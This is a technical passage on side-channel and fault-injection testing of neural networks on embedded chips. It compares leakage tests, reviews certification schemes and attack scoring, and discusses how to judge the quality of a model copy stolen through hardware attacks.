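To compare the method fairly with TVLA, Mikulec and colleagues needed a threshold with the same false-alarm rate as 4.5 for $t$, which is 6.8 in a million per sample. For large groups without a leak, $A^2$ has the same distribution as

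$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac{Z_j^2}{j(j+1)}$$

where the $Z_j$ are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. The average is 1, but there is no simple formula for the probability of very large values. They therefore used a Pearson curve, a flexible standard shape, with the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis (which describes how heavy the tails are). The curve exceeds 11.18 with the required probability.

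A curve that matches these four properties can still be inaccurate far out in the tail. The exact sum exceeds 11.18 with a probability of about 4 in a million, and the matching threshold would be about 10.7. ADLA is therefore slightly stricter than intended, which makes its result more convincing when it finds a leak that TVLA misses. The first version of the paper used a threshold of 11.99 because it counted only values of $t$ above 4.5, not those below −4.5.

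### The experiment on a shuffled neuron

The 784-input neuron ran on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, which performed the multiplications in a new random order on each run, using the shuffling method from *Make Shuffling Great Again*. That method had already withstood ordinary CPA on a neuron with seven inputs. A few hundred traces had been enough to recover a weight without shuffling, but 50,000 traces did not reveal its exponent or fraction when shuffling was used.

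Mikulec and colleagues ran two fixed-versus-random and two fixed-versus-fixed comparisons, changing only the first pixel. They used up to 25,000 traces per group, with 108,300 samples per trace. In a setting they considered representative, $A^2$ exceeded its threshold at three samples, while $t$ never exceeded 4.5. They concluded that ADLA can find leakage that TVLA does not detect as clearly.

They also applied the chi-squared test to the same four comparisons, using 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50 bins. With equal-width bins, 20 bins most often gave the strongest result in two comparisons, 30 in another and 50 in the last. With bins that each held about the same number of readings, the best number was 10 in two comparisons, 20 in another and 50 in the last. They see this as an argument for ADLA, which needs no bins. This is a fair practical point, but the best number of bins would also vary if there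 were no leak and the results reflected only noise.

A follow-up attack on the exponent of the first weight used 50,000 traces and two samples that ADLA had selected. The correct exponent ranked first, but it ranked lower with two samples that TVLA had selected.

### How many alarms to expect by chance

At the intended rate of 6.8 in a million, 108,300 independent samples would produce about 0.7 false alarms per comparison, or about three across all four comparisons. The chance of three or more in one comparison would be about 4%. At the more accurate rate of 4 in a million, the samples would produce about 0.4 false alarms per comparison, and the chance of three or more would be about 1%.

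So three alarms are more than chance would usually produce, but the evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. Bronchain and colleagues found dependence between samples, which can make false alarms at neighbouring samples occur together. Mikulec and colleagues also repeated the tests with trace counts from 250 to 25,000, which created more opportunities for a false alarm. Moos and colleagues saw isolated values above the threshold in their masked software too, and attributed them to the length of the traces. They calculated an 86% chance of at least one false alarm with 200,000 samples.

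Repeating the experiment, as Goodwill and colleagues require for the t-test, would settle the matter. $A^2$ has no sign, so the tester could check only whether the same sample exceeded the threshold both times, not whether the difference was in the same direction. Even so, at the intended false-alarm rate, two comparisons would both give a false alarm at the same sample somewhere in the trace only about once in 200,000 attempts. Mikulec and colleagues had four comparisons, but they do not report whether the same samples exceeded the threshold in more than one.

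### What the chip computes at the two samples

The attack used samples 85 and 108,106. Each multiplication takes about 138 samples, so sample 85 falls in the first multiplication of the run and sample 108,106 in the last or second-last.

The first pixel is unlikely to be the cause at sample 85. The chip handles that pixel first in only one run out of 784, or about 32 of the 25,000 runs in each group. Even if those 32 readings were the lowest in one group and the highest in the other, $A^2$ would average only about 1.3, compared with 1 when there is no leak. The tester would need about 800,000 traces per group for $A^2$ to average 11.18.

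If the value at sample 85 is not a false alarm, something else at the start of the run must differ between the groups. The order of the multiplications may be less random than intended, or the chip may still hold a value from the previous run. Mikulec and colleagues alternated between the two groups, so each run followed one from the other group. Schneider and Moradi recommend a random order, which would make each run's group independent of the previous run's.

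The later sample is a more plausible place for a leak. The chip adds each product to a running total, and near the end this total includes the first pixel's product in nearly every run. Shuffling changes when the chip adds each product but hardly changes the final sum, so a leak there would affect any shuffled neuron that does not also hide its total. However, a different total would usually change the average power too, and the chip would hold that total for some time, so it is odd that the t-test found nothing nearby in the representative setting.

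The first version of the paper raises a similar doubt. In that experiment, the chip also waited for a random time before each multiplication, and ADLA found two samples above the threshold with 850 traces per group. The higher peak was at sample 1,316. By then the chip could have completed at most about ten multiplications, so it had used the first pixel in at most about 11 of the 850 runs in each group.

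### One exponent out of a whole network

Getting the exponent right is better evidence of a leak than a high value of $A^2$, but it is only one result. Mikulec and colleagues shuffled their 50,000 traces into ten different orders and averaged the exponent's rank over them. This smooths the curve at smaller trace counts, but at 50,000 all ten orders contain the same traces, so the final rank comes from a single attack.

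They considered only weights between −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves about 14 possible exponents. If each were equally likely to rank first, the correct one would do so by chance about 7% of the time. The actual probability was probably somewhat higher, because each exponent's score came from its best-matching candidate weight, and the correct exponent covers about an eighth of the candidates, more than the average share.

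An attack can also find the right answer for the wrong reason. In the seven-input experiment, CPA recovered the sign of the weight despite the shuffling. The countermeasure's designers suspected that this was because most of the values in the calculation were positive. Repeating the new attack on several weights with different exponents would show whether its result depends on the weight or whether it favours one exponent regardless. Repeating it with randomly chosen pairs of samples would show how often an arbitrary pair does as well.

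If the recovery is genuine, the attacker learns that the weight's magnitude is between 0.0625 and 0.125, but not its sign or its 23 fraction bits. The exponent makes up 8 of the roughly 8.5 million bits in the network's 266,200 weights, and training never adjusted this weight. The attack might work on more useful weights, but recovering one exponent does not come close to copying the network.

### Choosing a test

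The t-test is still the best place to start. It is fast, its required trace count is easy to calculate, and it is hard to beat when a leak shifts the mean. For a masked chip, the tester should add the second-order test and continue to higher orders if the design has more than two shares.

The chi-squared test is worth adding when a chip handles its shares at the same moment, especially if there is little noise. It takes hardly any extra computing time, because the tester can calculate both test statistics from the same counts. The tester should choose the bins before looking at the results, because trying ten sets of bins and reporting the strongest result could raise the false-alarm rate almost tenfold.

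ADLA avoids that choice and is useful when the tester does not know how the distributions might differ. It must sort the readings at every sample or count how often each value occurs, and the formula above needs adjusting when the two groups share a reading value. Like the chi-squared test, it examines samples one at a time, so it cannot detect a leak that appears only when shares from different moments are combined.

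DL-LA is the most promising option for that kind of leak and for traces that are hard to align, both of which are likely in software and on accelerators. It makes most sense when less demanding tests have found nothing and the laboratory can collect the extra traces and provide the extra computing time. DL-LA may need thousands of traces to confirm a simple leak that a t-test can show with 40.

Shuffling means that the chip rarely performs the operation of interest at any given moment, and none of these tests solves that problem. A tester who can switch the shuffling off, or who can rearrange the traces using the known order of each run, can look for the leak directly. The tester can then estimate how much protection the shuffling adds, instead of relying on a few samples among 108,300 to cross a threshold.

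## How certification laboratories rate physical attacks

A manufacturer can have an outside laboratory evaluate a chip's resistance to physical attacks in two ways. In a conformance test, the laboratory follows a fixed procedure and the product passes or fails. In an attack-based evaluation, the laboratory tries to break the product and scores how much effort a successful attack takes. Both were developed for cryptographic keys, and attack-based evaluation is harder to apply to neural networks than it first appears.

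### The fixed test in ISO/IEC 17825

ISO/IEC 17825 is the international standard for testing cryptographic modules against side-channel attacks. A module is the chip, circuit board or program that performs the encryption. A related standard, ISO/IEC 19790, defines four security levels for modules, and the side-channel tests apply to the top two. Whitnall and Oswald examined the first edition, from 2016, which set these limits:

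| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Longest measurement for one test | 6 hours | 24 hours |
| Longest measurement overall | 72 hours | 288 hours |
| Noise reduction | Averaging over 10 | Spectrum analysis |

The 2016 edition adopted most of Goodwill's procedure, including the repeated experiment, but allowed a false-alarm rate of 5% at each sample, which corresponds to a threshold of about 1.96 for $t$ instead of 4.5. Even with the repetition, a chip that does not leak would fail more than half the time if its traces had 600 samples, and 99.8% of the time if they had 5,000. Whitnall and Oswald concluded that a laboratory that followed the standard exactly would fail practically every device.

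The test could also miss real leaks. For a leak with a standardised difference of 0.04, they calculated a 9% chance of detection at any one sample at level 3 and 99% at level 4. The 9% assumes 10,000 traces across both groups. The standard was unclear about whether it meant this or 10,000 in each group, which would raise the chance to about 27%. An unprotected chip usually leaks at many samples, and with 30 leaks of this size in the trace, the level 3 test would find at least one 93% of the time. For a difference of 0.001, the chance of detection at any one sample was about one in a thousand at either level.

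Whitnall and Oswald suspect that the trace counts came from an older American standard, FIPS 140-2, whose tests were based on attacks and therefore needed fewer traces. They recommend a stricter threshold, more traces, and testing in two stages. The laboratory would first explore the device to find where it probably leaks, then collect fresh traces for a small number of well-chosen tests.

The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), replaced the 2016 text in January 2024. Its foreword lists three main changes: test methods updated to follow research, a new introduction on the level of security to expect, and numbered requirements. Trace counts and the false-alarm rate are not on the list, so it is unclear from the foreword whether the revision corrected the statistical errors. ISO/IEC's final draft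 (2023) kept separate time limits and pass conditions for levels 3 and 4.

The new introduction says that the method can provide only low to medium assurance, because the laboratory treats the device as a closed box and does not adapt the test to its countermeasures. Attackers with more resources may succeed against a product that has passed. The introduction also recommends different pass criteria for different classes of device, such as a chip that runs a single program and one with a complex operating system. Separate criteria would matter for the Jetson and the Edge TPU, whose system software disturbs the timing of every trace.

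Another limit is that the test looks for leakage while the module uses a key in a cryptographic operation, but not while the key travels over an internal connection. The same exclusion would be serious for a neural network, because an NPU may move millions of weights from memory during each inference. The usual comparison of fixed and random inputs cannot assess that traffic either.

### What the US programme requires

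FIPS 140-3 is the American standard for cryptographic modules. NIST and its Canadian counterpart validate products against it, using test results from accredited laboratories. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, the standard relies on the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 and the 2017 edition of the accompanying test requirements.

Despite this, a module at level 3 or 4 apparently does not have to pass a side-channel test in practice. In March 2020, NIST replaced the annex on side-channel tests with its own document, SP 800-140F, but it has not yet defined the requirements the document was meant to contain. A revision has been in draft since August 2021. In the meantime, the programme instructs vendors in its guidance to describe any side-channel defences under a general heading for "other attacks". NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, a log of changes to that guidance, shows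 no change to this rule between July 2023 and 20 November 2026.

The 2025 edition of ISO/IEC's *Test requirements for cryptographic modules* includes a section on side-channel security at levels 3 and 4. The American FIPS 140-3 programme still uses the 2017 edition, so a FIPS 140-3 certificate is not evidence that anyone has tested a chip for leakage.

Even a strict side-channel requirement would protect only the secrets the standards cover. ISO/IEC gives keys, passwords, PINs and biometric login data as examples. A chip could protect the key that decrypts a stored network but leak the decrypted weights during inference, without violating any requirement for the cryptographic module.

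### Developer, laboratory and certifier

Common Criteria evaluations leave more to the laboratory's judgement. One example of the procedure is TÜV Rheinland's (2022) certification of a set of AES encryption cores developed by Rambus. Cores are circuit designs that Rambus sells to other companies to build into their chips. Rambus now owns Cryptography Research, where power analysis and TVLA originated.

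The developer starts by writing a security target, which describes the product, the secrets it protects, the threats it faces and the defences the developer claims for it. It also defines the target of evaluation (TOE), the exact part of the product that the laboratory will examine. For the Rambus cores, the laboratory was SGS Brightsight in Delft, which checked the developer's evidence and tested the product. TÜV Rheinland's Dutch subsidiary, the certifier, reviewed the laboratory's work and issued the certificate.

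The SCU Inside System Committee's *Protection Profile for Single Chip Microcontroller equipped with a secure cryptographic unit* (2022), a Japanese template for evaluating microcontrollers, places application software outside the logical boundary of the target of evaluation (TOE), even though that software is stored inside the chip. A neural network in the application software would therefore sit inside a certified chip without being part of what the laboratory evaluated. According to the template, the TOE also cannot determine which data needs protection, so the developer of the finished device has to decide that and call the encryption functions.

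Two scales describe how demanding an evaluation is. The evaluation assurance level (EAL) runs from 1 to 7 and sets how thoroughly the laboratory examines the design, documentation, development process and tests. AVA_VAN runs from 1 to 5 and sets how strong an attacker the product must resist. Each EAL includes a minimum AVA_VAN level, and the developer can choose a higher one. The table shows how the two scales correspond, with the point thresholds from *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, the scoring guide that European certification bodies use for smart cards and similar devices.

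| AVA_VAN level | Attacker to resist | Lowest acceptable score for a successful attack | Included in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic | 16 | EAL1 to EAL3 |
| 3 | Enhanced-basic | 21 | EAL4 |
| 4 | Moderate | 25 | EAL5 |
| 5 | High | 31 | EAL6 and EAL7 |

A high score means that an attack is difficult. If an attack on a smart card scores 24, the card can still meet AVA_VAN.3 but not AVA_VAN.4. The result depends only on the easiest attack. Common Criteria has a separate scale for general IT products, so a score is hard to interpret unless the scale is named.

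The Rambus cores have an EAL4 certificate "augmented with" AVA_VAN.5. The laboratory examined the design about as deeply as for any EAL4 product, with some additions, but assumed the strongest class of attacker, which the EAL alone does not indicate.

### How the points add up

The scoring guide divides every attack into two phases. Identification covers everything needed to develop the attack and make it work once. Exploitation covers repeating it on another copy of the product, using what the attacker learned the first time. The evaluator scores each phase and adds the two scores.

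PSA Certified (2024), an evaluation scheme for connected devices, publishes a version of the smart-card table. Each cell lists the points for identification, followed by the points for exploitation.

| Factor | Lowest | | | | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to an hour: 0, 0 | Up to a day: 1, 3 | Up to a week: 2, 4 | Up to a month: 3, 6 | Longer: 5, 8 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0, 0 | Proficient: 2, 2 | | | Expert: 5, 4 |
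| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0, 0 | Restricted: 2, 2 | Sensitive: 4, 3 | | Critical: 6, 5 |
| Number of devices | Under 10: 0, 0 | Under 30: 1, 2 | Under 100: 2, 4 | | Over 100: 3, 6 |
| Equipment | None: 0, 0 | Standard: 1, 2 | Specialised: 3, 4 | Bespoke: 5, 6 | Several bespoke: 7, 8 |

The smart-card guide has a further factor for open samples, which are devices that the attacker can program or whose secrets the attacker already knows. It also gives extra points if an attack needs experts from several fields.

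One of PSA Certified's worked examples is power analysis of AES. An expert takes up to a month to develop the attack with ChipWhisperer, an inexpensive open-source measurement kit, and a proficient person then takes up to a week to repeat it. The attack scores 9 points for identification and 8 for exploitation, 17 in total. A better-protected chip might require a high-end oscilloscope and up to a month to repeat the attack, which raises the total to 23. If developing the attack takes more than a month, the total is 25.

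AVA_VAN.5 is demanding. Suppose an attack takes an expert with specialised equipment more than a month to develop, and another expert with the same equipment more than a month to repeat. If it requires only public information and a few devices, it still scores only 29 on the smart-card scale, and a product with that weakness would not qualify.

The scale is also coarse. At 20 traces per second, the rate in Goodwill's measurements, recording 300,000 traces takes about four hours and recording ten million takes about six days. If recording accounted for all the time an attack took, this 33-fold increase would add one point in each phase. A countermeasure that looks impressive in a research paper may therefore barely change a product's rating.

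### An imagined rating for stolen weights

Suppose a doorbell camera runs an unprotected image network on a microcontroller. An attacker buys the camera, measures its electromagnetic emissions and recovers the weights accurately enough to build a working copy of the network. The scores below, which are illustrative and not a laboratory's rating, show two ways of scoring the exploitation phase.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation by measuring a second doorbell | Exploitation by copying the weights |
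|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a month: 3 | Up to a month: 6 | Up to an hour: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Number of devices | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 | Under 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 2 |
| Subtotal | 11 | 12 | 2 |
| **Total with identification** | | **23** | **13** |

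The doorbell would satisfy AVA_VAN.3 on the smart-card scale with 23 points, but it would not satisfy any level with 13. The 10-point difference comes entirely from what counts as repeating the attack. Bank cards have different keys, so a thief who has broken one still has to measure the next. Doorbells of the same model all run the same network, so a thief who has the weights from one doesn't need to attack another.

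The lower score seems more appropriate for theft of the model. PSA Certified already gives the lower score to attacks that reveal shared secrets in its examples of glitch attacks, which briefly disturb a chip so that it skips a security check. An attack that reveals a secret common to all devices scores 13, because a layman can then use the secret anywhere, while one that requires repeating the glitch on every device scores 20.

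In the PSA Certified table, identification can score at most 26 points and copying a file adds two, so the total cannot exceed 28. By these factors alone, no successful extraction of shared weights could reach the 31 points required for AVA_VAN.5, however difficult it was. A neural network could meet that level only if the laboratory found no practical attack or used the additional factors in the smart-card guide.

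Encrypting the weights with a different key on each device would not change the score, because the attack happens after decryption. Giving each device slightly different weights would not help much either, since any one of the networks is worth stealing.

### Factors without an agreed value

The time needed to extract a network depends on how good the copy has to be. In Qaiss and colleagues' simulations, a useful copy took far fewer traces than an exact one would. The evaluator and developer would have to agree on a measure of success before anyone could fill in the first row of the table.

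Evaluators also cannot easily shorten the test of a network by carrying out part of an attack and estimating how long the rest would take, as PSA Certified allows. Recovering one AES key byte gives them a reasonable idea of the effort for the other fifteen, but they learn much less about a network's tenth layer from recovering part of its first, because layers differ in size and errors in early weights make the predictions for later ones unreliable.

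The score for knowledge depends on how the attacker learns the layer structure. If the manufacturer used a well-known public architecture, the attacker needs only public information, which scores zero. PSA Certified counts details obtained through exhaustive reverse engineering as sensitive, which scores four points in the identification phase. But Batina's team could read some of the structure from the traces, and an evaluator might count that work only as elapsed time.

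Smart-card makers control who can get open samples, which are cards with known keys, so an attack that needs one earns extra points. Anyone can buy a development board with a common microcontroller and load a network with known weights onto it, so needing an open sample should probably add no points there. But if the neural processing unit is part of a custom chip that accepts only software signed by the manufacturer, an open sample may be very hard to get.

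Weight extraction may need one expert in side channels and another in machine learning. The smart-card guide gives an attack seven points instead of five if identifying it takes experts from several fields. PSA Certified's table has no row for this, and its example timing attack on AES scores five points even though it needs both a hardware expert and a software expert.

Neither table has a row for training data. An attacker who has some can retrain a rough copy of the network until it works well, which may save weeks of measurement. The data is easy to get if the network was trained on public photographs, but getting it may be the hardest part of the attack if the network was trained on a hospital's scans. An evaluator could try to count the data under knowledge or equipment, but two laboratories might well score it differently.

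Laboratories can still rate attacks despite these problems. They already use judgement when rating attacks on smart cards, and they harmonise their scores by discussing attacks with one another. Whitnall and Oswald note that an industry group called JHAS decides which attacks are relevant for high-security evaluations, although it does not publish the list. Laboratories would need a similar set of shared examples for neural networks.

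### Shorter evaluations with SESIP and PSA Certified

A full Common Criteria evaluation is too slow and expensive for many cheap connected devices. SESIP (Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms) adapts the method for them. Its five levels range from a self-assessment to resistance against the AVA_VAN.5 attacker. It also provides a catalogue of security functions, so developers don't have to write their own. Device makers can reuse the results for a certified chip instead of paying to evaluate it again.

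PSA Certified, which began with the chip designer Arm, mostly follows the SESIP method. It concentrates on the root of trust, the small part of a chip that all other security functions depend on. The laboratory has a fixed amount of time, so it first analyses the risks and then tries the attacks most likely to succeed. If the easiest attack would take too long to test, the laboratory can test a quicker one that needs better equipment and use the result as a guide.

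| PSA Certified level | Scores of attacks the device must resist | Physical access when repeating the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 15 | Out of scope |
| 3 | 0 to 20 | In scope |
| 4 | 0 to 24 | In scope |

Each upper limit is one point below a smart-card threshold, so levels 2, 3 and 4 match the attackers of AVA_VAN.2, 3 and 4. A product fails if even one attack within the range succeeds. The laboratory must also test attacks that it has scored just above the limit, in case they are easier than it estimated.

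At level 2, a physical attack counts only if it reveals a secret that works on every device without further physical access. Power analysis with ChipWhisperer scores 17, and it would remain out of scope even if better tools lowered that to the limit of 15, because the attacker has to measure each device. Shared weights are a secret of the kind the rule describes, so the imagined theft from the doorbell would be in scope if the evaluation covered the network.

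The published attack list lets developers see in advance which attacks to expect in these short evaluations and challenge the evaluator's scores before certification. For each attack, it describes the general method and often includes a worked example of the scoring and the tests a laboratory might run. The list, which several competing laboratories helped write, is explicitly not exhaustive.

The list covers secure start-up, isolation between programs, storage, updates, cryptography, debugging and other functions of the root of trust. It has no category for neural network inference. It also assumes that the attacker can already run code in the ordinary part of the chip, where most applications run, and gives no points for gaining that access. A manufacturer who puts a neural network in that part of the chip cannot rely on the certificate to protect it.

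Adding neural networks to the list would require at least three kinds of entry, because stealing the weights, reconstructing a user's input and forcing a wrong answer are different attacks. An attacker needs to steal the weights only once for all devices, but must attack a user's own device to reconstruct that user's inputs. The evaluator should therefore score the exploitation phase in full for input reconstruction.

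### An accelerator whose secret is a key

The Rambus AES core that TÜV Rheinland certified is also an accelerator, a block of hardware that performs one kind of calculation faster than a general-purpose processor. Chip makers connect it to the rest of their design, much as they do with an NPU. The certificate therefore shows that a laboratory can evaluate an accelerator design against the strongest class of attacker without certifying a complete consumer product.

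Physical attacks are much easier to rate on AES than they would be on a neural network. The AES calculation is standardised, a key is at most 32 bytes long, and the laboratory can immediately check whether it has recovered the right one. Evaluators have also had more than two decades to compare attacks on AES. An NPU runs whatever network the customer loads, so its developer would have to specify which networks, number formats and compiler settings the evaluation covers.

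The certificate applies only to one version of the cores in the configuration that the laboratory evaluated, and it is valid from 29 July 2022 to 29 July 2027. Placing a core next to other circuits or using a different manufacturing process may change how the core leaks, so a chip maker who does either would need to check the finished chip. Other countries recognize evaluation work only up to EAL2 under the worldwide Common Criteria arrangement, but up to EAL7 under the European agreement.

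### Fault injection and the work at CEA-Leti

In the product name of the Rambus cores, DPA stands for differential power analysis and FIA for fault injection attacks. In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the chip while it is working, for example with a brief change in voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser, and exploits the resulting error. PSA Certified gives the example of an attack on a common fast method for computing RSA signatures, which it scores at 19. A single faulty signature can be enough to reveal the private key.

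Leakage tests do not cover fault attacks. They are run on a chip that is working normally, so a design with perfect masking could pass and still fail when an attacker disturbs the chip. Attack-based evaluations include both side-channel and fault attacks, which is a strong reason to prefer them for devices that attackers can hold.

CEA-Leti, a French research institute in Grenoble with a licensed evaluation laboratory, has begun to adapt these methods to neural networks. Its researchers mostly work with 32-bit microcontrollers of the kind used in connected devices. In *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*, Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022) studied how to recover floating-point weights step by step from a fast microcontroller. They listed the remaining obstacles to extracting a complete network and singled out the biases as a critical problem.

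In *Evaluation of Parameter-based Attacks against Embedded Neural Networks with Laser Injection*, Dumont, Hector and colleagues (2023) studied fault attacks and presented the work as preparation for certification. Earlier simulations had suggested that changing a few well-chosen bits in a network's stored weights could ruin its accuracy. The team carried out a version of this attack on a real microcontroller with a laser, using simulation to choose the most sensitive bits that the laser could change.

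A time-limited evaluation needs that kind of selection. With 8-bit weights, even the small digit-recognition network that Mikulec's team used would contain about 2.1 million bits, and testing each bit once, at one attempt per second, would take almost 25 days. Simulation reduces the search, but the laboratory then needs access to the weights, which an attacker would not normally have. The evaluator must decide whether to add points for that knowledge or treat it only as a way to save time in the laboratory.

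Faults can also reveal weights. In *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (2023), Hector, Moëllic and colleagues used the fact that if forcing a stored bit to a certain value changes the network's answer, the bit must have had the other value. If the answer stays the same, the bit may already have had that value, or the input may not have been sensitive to it, so the attack needs carefully chosen inputs. With about 1,500 specially made inputs, they recovered at least 90% of the most significant bits of a convolutional network's weights. They then trained a copy with only 8% of the original training data, and it was nearly as accurate as the original. The attack doesn't require power measurements, so masking designed only to hide leakage might not stop it.

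Attackers can also target the program that runs the network. In *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* (2023), Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues used electromagnetic pulses and a laser to make a microcontroller skip single instructions during inference, which could change the network's prediction. Breier, Hou and colleagues had already shown in *DeepLaser* (2018) that using a laser to disturb the calculation of activation functions could cause wrong classifications.

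These attacks score very differently. Recovering the weights with a laser takes a lot of effort the first time and almost none afterwards, so it would get few points for exploitation. To make a face-recognition lock accept the wrong person, the attacker must bring the equipment to that particular lock and repeat the fault. PSA Certified expects laser attacks of this second kind to score 21 or more, which would put them beyond level 3. A lock could therefore earn a good rating against forced errors even if an attack with a much lower score could recover the network's weights from the same chip with the same laser.

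## What "secure" should mean for an edge model

A laboratory can rate an attack only after someone has defined success. An attack on a smart card succeeds if it recovers the key. Under the same rule, an attack on a neural network would succeed only if it recovered every weight exactly, so a chip could pass even if attackers could make a copy of its model that works as well as the original.

### A nearly correct key and a nearly correct network

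The digit-recognition network that Mikulec and colleagues took their neuron from has 266,610 parameters (266,200 weights and 410 biases). If an attack recovers each parameter with a probability of 0.999, the copy will have about 267 errors on average, and the chance of no errors is about 1 in $10^{116}$. An attack that recovers each byte of a 16-byte AES key with the same probability gets the whole key 98.4% of the time.

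If an attacker recovers a 16-byte key with one wrong byte, decryption fails, so the attacker notices at once and can try the 4,080 keys that differ from it in a single byte. The attacker can't find errors in a stolen network's weights this way, because one wrong weight rarely changes an answer.

For the same reason, the errors may not matter. Suppose the trained weights average zero and the wrong ones are random numbers with the same spread. If 0.1% of the weights are wrong, the error in each neuron's sum is about $\sqrt{0.002}$, or 4.5%, of that sum's usual spread. Errors this small should mostly change answers that were already borderline.

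A single error can still ruin the copy if it is large enough. In 32-bit floating point, an error in the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.1 into about $3.4 \times 10^{37}$, which would far outweigh the other terms in the neuron's sum. A careful thief would discard such an implausible value. With 8-bit integers, the error in a weight is at most 255 quantization steps.

An evaluator who knows the true weights can measure the effect of errors directly. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) does this for memory errors in chips that run at low voltage, by flipping random bits in the stored weights and averaging the network's test error over many such patterns. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) adds a bound on how far this average is likely to be from the true one. To apply the method to theft, the evaluator would have to imitate the errors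 that real attacks make, which may be concentrated in certain layers. The 2020 paper also recommends training networks with randomly damaged weights to make them more tolerant of errors, but this would presumably make a thief's imperfect copy work better too.

Partial recovery also helps an attacker much more with a neural network than with an AES key. Batina and colleagues could stop after recovering a weight's sign, its exponent and the top seven bits of its fraction. Those 16 of the 32 bits determine the weight to within 0.8%. An attacker who knows half the bits of a 128-bit AES key still has $2^{64}$ keys to try.

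Large errors in early weights can spoil an attacker's predictions for later ones, but the effects of small errors tend to fade. Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest step its number format allows and tracked the partial sums that followed. Within a few additions, rounding had made more than 80% of the sums identical to the correct ones. The attack can therefore continue despite a small error, but the attacker gets no sign that an earlier guess was wrong, so going back to correct mistakes is unlikely to work.

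### Replacing a stolen secret

A bank can cancel a card whose key has been stolen and issue a new one, but if a camera's neural network is stolen, the copy will keep working even after the manufacturer retrains the network and sends out an update. Retraining is also expensive. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) cites a Google model that cost about $61,000 in hardware for each training run, and notes that the design work before the final run often costs more.

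A network also reveals information through its normal outputs. Cryptographers designed AES so that even a huge number of inputs and outputs reveals practically nothing about the key. But anyone can label photographs with the outputs of a camera's network and train a new network on the labeled photographs. Side-channel protections don't prevent this kind of copying.

### Measuring a stolen copy

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish a copy's accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer, from its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original. If the original is right on 90 of 100 images, a copy that repeats all its mistakes has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. A copy that is right on 95 images is more accurate, but its fidelity can't exceed 95%. A competitor who wants a good product cares about accuracy, while an attacker who wants to find inputs that fool the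 original needs fidelity.

Comparing a stolen copy's weights with the original's can be misleading, because models with different weights can give identical outputs. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the model's outputs unchanged, as does reordering the neurons within a layer. Jagielski and colleagues call exact recovery of the weights a strawman because nobody can identify them from outputs alone.

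*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) shows how far apart the measures can be. Its attack uses electromagnetic traces only to compare whether neurons are on or off, that is, whether the sum entering ReLU is positive or negative. The attacker takes one input that switches a neuron on and another that switches it off, tests the point halfway between them, and keeps halving the gap. After about 40 comparisons, the attacker has an input for which the sum is almost exactly zero.

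Enough of these points determine the neuron's weights up to a common factor. For example, if the sum is zero at both (1, 2) and (2, 5), it must be a multiple of $3x_1 - x_2 - 1$. The size of the factor doesn't matter, for the reason Jagielski and colleagues give, and the attacker finds its sign when attacking the next layer.

The table shows results for three networks that classify small colour photographs. The last column gives the share of adversarial examples that were made with the copy and also fooled the original, across three ways of making them.

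| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in a weight | Fidelity | Adversarial examples that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 64-bit | 935,370 | 77 million | 4.3 | 97.2% | 90–99% |
| Fully connected, 32-bit | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 9.2 | 93.2% | 90–98% |
| Shortened MobileNet, 32-bit | 5,234 | 400,000 | 13 | 88.4% | 97–99% |

The copy of MobileNet, an image network for small devices, had the lowest fidelity, but its adversarial examples transferred at least 97% of the time. Most of its wrong answers came from the last layer, which has no ReLU to attack. When Coqueret and colleagues replaced that layer with the original, fidelity rose to 99.56%.

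These extractions assume that one trace always shows a neuron's state correctly. On the real microcontroller, one trace was right 85.9% of the time, and a majority vote over 13 traces 99.9% of the time. A real attack would therefore need roughly 13 traces per query, and about 4% of the points it found would still be wrong.

Side-channel researchers often report the rank of the correct value instead, which is the number of wrong candidates that score higher. *Kraken* reports ranks of 0, 4 and 11 for three weights of a language model, out of 5,106 candidates each. It uses two million traces, measured from a metre away through glass, and assumes that the attacker already knows the seven preceding weights.

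For a cipher, a rank of 4 is nearly as good as success, because the attacker can test the few remaining keys. A thief copying a model can't test every combination of candidates for thousands of weights. However, a wrong candidate may be numerically close enough to the right one to do the copy no harm. The rank is therefore useful for comparing attacks on a single weight, but it is a poor measure of the copy's quality.

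### Weights, architecture, inputs and answers

Most attackers of a smart card want its key, but an edge model has at least four assets, which attract different attackers.

| Asset | Typical attacker | What the attacker can do | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A competitor who buys the product | Choose inputs and record the device for months | A copy good enough to sell or to plan further attacks |
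| Architecture | The same competitor | Record a few runs | The number, types and sizes of the layers |
| Inputs | Someone with a probe near another person's device | Record each input once, without choosing it | The input, or only its category |
| Correct answers | A burglar at a face-recognition lock | Alter the input or disturb the chip | A wrong answer that opens the door |

The training data is a fifth asset if it contains private records, because a good copy of the network can help an attacker find out whether a particular record was used to train it.

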